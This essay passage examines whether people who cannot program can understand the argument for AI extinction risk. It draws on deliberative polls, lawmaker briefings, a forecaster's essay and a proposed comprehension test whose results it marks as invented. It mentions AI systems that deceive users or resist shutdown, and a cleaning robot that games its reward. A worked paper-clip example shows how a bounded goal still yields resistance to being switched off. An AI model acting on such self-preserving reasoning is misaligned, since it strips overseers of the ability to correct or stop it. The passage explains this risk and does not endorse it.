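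The audience's median estimate was already 50% before anyone spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Nobody surveyed a comparison group that heard a different talk, so the argument's effect can't be separated from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people. The paper acknowledges that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher number. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and was one of the paper's two authors.

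The survey asked people about their jobs but not whether they could program, and none of its questions tested comprehension.

### Random samples and balanced materials

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in the 1980s, is meant to avoid an audience of enthusiasts. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first poll a random, representative sample of citizens. They then give these people balanced reading material, arrange small-group discussions, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and poll them again.

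Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, used this method in Norway. Participants considered whether public agencies should use AI to help decide where refugees go, how to get people off welfare and into work, and who should get parole. On the whole, they became more supportive of these uses after learning more about them.

The Norwegian study also had a control group, so the researchers could separate the event's effect from the effects of news and other outside influences. But the event combined reading, discussion and meeting experts, so they couldn't tell whether knowledge alone changed anyone's mind.

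The Norwegians became more favourable towards AI, while the Harvard audience became more worried. These results are compatible, since a person can welcome a computer's help in placing refugees and still fear a system that nobody can switch off. But they make it hard to claim that learning more about AI generally makes people more or less worried, and the topic they learn about probably matters more than how much they learn.

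More recent deliberative polls have also dealt with everyday uses of AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado who took part in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not focus on chatbots or other systems that generate text and images.

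Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes an event held a month later with a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. Meta organised it with the Stanford lab and several other companies, including Microsoft. One of the guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which assumes that they see some. A participant could spend a long time on that question without considering whether an agent might resist correction.

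These polls show that organisers can teach a random sample about AI, but not whether such a sample could follow the argument about extinction. Some earlier deliberative polls did measure gains in knowledge, according to *DeliberationBench*, so a future poll could test this too. It would need questions that participants can't answer from memory, such as what a robot will learn from a reward they have never seen before, rather than whether a law they have read about covers landlords.

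### Briefings for legislators

Legislators have little time to study AI, and most have small staffs that are busy with other work. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings of about 45 minutes in which ControlAI, the group that campaigns on extinction risk, briefed British parliamentarians. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had done little more than use a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

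García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls parliamentarians' surprise on learning that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. Their surprise is consistent with the Searchlight poll, in which a third of Americans thought that programmers write the rules a chatbot follows when it produces text.

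To explain this, García Martínez recommends saying "AI is grown, not built" and then describing how developers train a network on data. She also warns briefers that some people think a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. One parliamentarian trusted a company's board to stop any project that was too dangerous. A briefer can challenge all these beliefs without mentioning code, though nobody checked whether the parliamentarians still held them a month later.

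Her most effective opening was to show parliamentarians a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, instead of claiming on her own authority that AI might cause extinction. The signatories included Nobel Prize winners and the heads of leading AI companies, and some parliamentarians were struck to see Bill Gates among them. Relying on experts is reasonable for people who have to vote on subjects as different as medicines and railways, but it can lead them to support a position before they have heard any reason to expect a catastrophe.

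Her comparison with other dangerous industries does contain an argument. Engineers must show that a bridge will stand before people drive over it, and drug companies must show that a medicine is safe, so AI companies should have to do the same. But safety is harder to show for AI. Engineers can calculate the heaviest load a bridge is likely to carry and design it to bear several times as much. Nobody knows the equivalent of that load for a trained model, because its developers can't try every prompt. If no company could prove that a superintelligent system was safe, the rule would amount to a ban, which is what ControlAI now wants. A parliamentarian who saw this would have understood more than one who only agreed that AI should be as safe as a bridge.

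ControlAI measures its success mainly by how many parliamentarians sign its statement, which says that experts have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. García Martínez treats taking a public stance as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue. But a parliamentarian could sign because they trust the experts or favour regulation in general, without being able to explain the danger.

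About one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had signed by May 2025. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 signatories a year later and puts the rate at about 48.5% of those who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. Its two authors disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The two rates may not cover the same people, and even a real increase wouldn't show that the explanations had improved, since García Martínez says parliamentarians found it easier to join once they saw trusted colleagues doing so.

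She also knows that politicians seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judges them by what they do. Their actions are a sensible measure of support, but they don't reveal misunderstandings. The people who accepted a meeting may also have been more receptive than those who ignored her emails. Advocates elsewhere have had less success. One group in Washington found that when it mentioned a ban on superintelligence, congressional staffers tended to stare blankly and end the meeting.

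The briefings provide only limited evidence on whether people who cannot program can understand AI risk. García Martínez found that whether parliamentarians had a background in computer science affected the character of a meeting more than their political party did, but she doesn't say how. Those with the background may have understood more, or they may only have asked different questions.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of a congressional subcommittee discussed AI-generated pornography of real people and government workers who might give chatbots sensitive data. One member, John McGuire, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had concluded that doing so was immoral. His worry is close to the technical idea of misalignment, though he may not have thought of it that way. Someone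 would have had to ask him how the system came to have that view, and whether an engineer could simply remove it, to find out.

### A forecaster examines the argument

In 2023 a man who forecasts financial asset prices for a living explained in an essay why he did not believe AI was more than 90% likely to kill everyone. He said he knew little about programming. He knew the argument mostly from online essays, which he found full of jargon and far too long.

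He had nevertheless understood a good deal. He accepted that machines could become much more intelligent than people, that intelligence would not make them kind, and that a machine could kill people without hating them. One of his doubts about the later steps was that an AI's goal might have an upper limit, which the AI would reach and then "be content". He saw no reason to expect such a machine to copy itself endlessly, as if it had an animal's urge to reproduce.

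Suppose an AI has the modest goal of keeping one paper clip in a drawer for a year. It scores 1 if the clip is still there at the end and 0 if it is not, so a second paper clip is worth nothing to it. The AI can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Chance that the clip stays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 95% | 0.95 |
| Lock the drawer | 97% | 0.97 |
| Lock the drawer and prevent anyone from switching the AI off | 99% | 0.99 |

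An AI that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will resist being switched off, even though it can never score more than 1. The limit means it has no reason to make more paper clips, but it still has a reason to protect the one it has. A commenter on the essay gave the same answer in general terms, saying that such a machine would still have to guard against power cuts and attacks.

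The objection therefore fails as he stated it, but part of it is sound. If the AI lost 0.05 points for each extra precaution, locking the drawer would score 0.92 and the most secure plan 0.89, so the AI would do nothing more. An AI that was satisfied with any plan above 90% would also leave the drawer alone. The safety of a modest goal depends on whether developers can train a system to have limits like these and to keep them as it becomes more capable.

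Knowing how to program would not have helped him much here. The answer depends on expected values, which a financial forecaster probably uses more often than most programmers do. He lacked a fact about training, and had guessed that an AI would try to minimise its "loss", the measure of error that training reduces. The coin agent is a counterexample, because its success in training was consistent with two different goals. A programmer who had never trained a model could easily have made the same guess, and hearing about the coin agent would correct it in a few minutes.

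The forecaster rejected several steps of the argument but still thought that even a 5% chance of extinction would probably make AI the greatest extinction risk of the next five years.

He is only one person, and a numerate one who cared enough to write a long essay. But his case supports one reader's reply that a researcher can explain any point to a layperson, though the listener will no longer be a layperson by the end. If that is true, the useful questions are how much instruction people need and whether more instruction eventually stops helping those who can't program.

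### A test of comprehension

Researchers could answer that question by teaching programmers and non-programmers the same material and then testing what they can work out for themselves. They might recruit 100 people who have never programmed, 100 professional programmers who have never trained a model, and 100 people who have trained one. The second group would show whether experience with ordinary software misleads people about AI, as the 2025 essay on software beliefs suggests.

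Everyone would first take a test of careful reasoning on a subject unrelated to computers. Half of each group, chosen at random, would then have a two-hour lesson covering the spam filter, the coin agent, the steps of the basic argument and the best objections to it, with time for questions. The other half would take the final test before having the lesson. Comparing the two halves would show how much people learned from the lesson and how much they already knew.

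The test would use cases that the lesson had not mentioned:

- A company rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt. What might the robot learn to do besides cleaning?
- A chatbot has revealed a customer's address, and a manager asks an engineer to delete the line of code responsible. Why might this be impossible?
- Suppose training always gave a system exactly the goal its developers intended. Which step of the basic argument would fail?
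- A speaker says that AI will soon write better music than people and will therefore probably destroy us. What is missing?
- Another speaker says that a machine without feelings would never resist being switched off. What is wrong with this?

Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who expects a catastrophe could both answer all of these correctly. To keep the test neutral, experts from both camps should agree on the answers in advance and drop any question they can't agree on. Markers should not know who wrote which answers. Researchers could also ask participants how worried they were, as long as the answer didn't affect the score.

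Average scores would not settle the dispute, because the claim is that people who can't program are unable to judge the argument, not that they do somewhat worse. The researchers should therefore choose a pass mark in advance and count how many people reach it. The results might look like this:

| Group | Passed without the lesson | Passed after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Never programmed | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
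| Programmers who have never trained a model | 4 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Have trained a model | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

These invented results would show that programmers do better, though perhaps only because they reasoned more carefully to begin with. The first test could help to check this. The results would also show that being able to program isn't necessary, since 20 non-programmers passed. If almost none had passed, the case that it is necessary would be stronger but still incomplete, because a better or longer lesson might have helped them.

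Someone who believes that understanding AI risk requires programming could object that people can learn to answer such questions without learning to notice a new confusion on their own. The test should therefore include a longer argument with a flaw that nobody has pointed out, such as one that uses "goal" first for what the developers want and later for what the system does. Non-programmers would have to find where the meaning changes, but they would not have to be fluent enough to pass for specialists. The researchers could repeat this part a month later with a different argument to find out whether people had kept the skill or only remembered the lesson.
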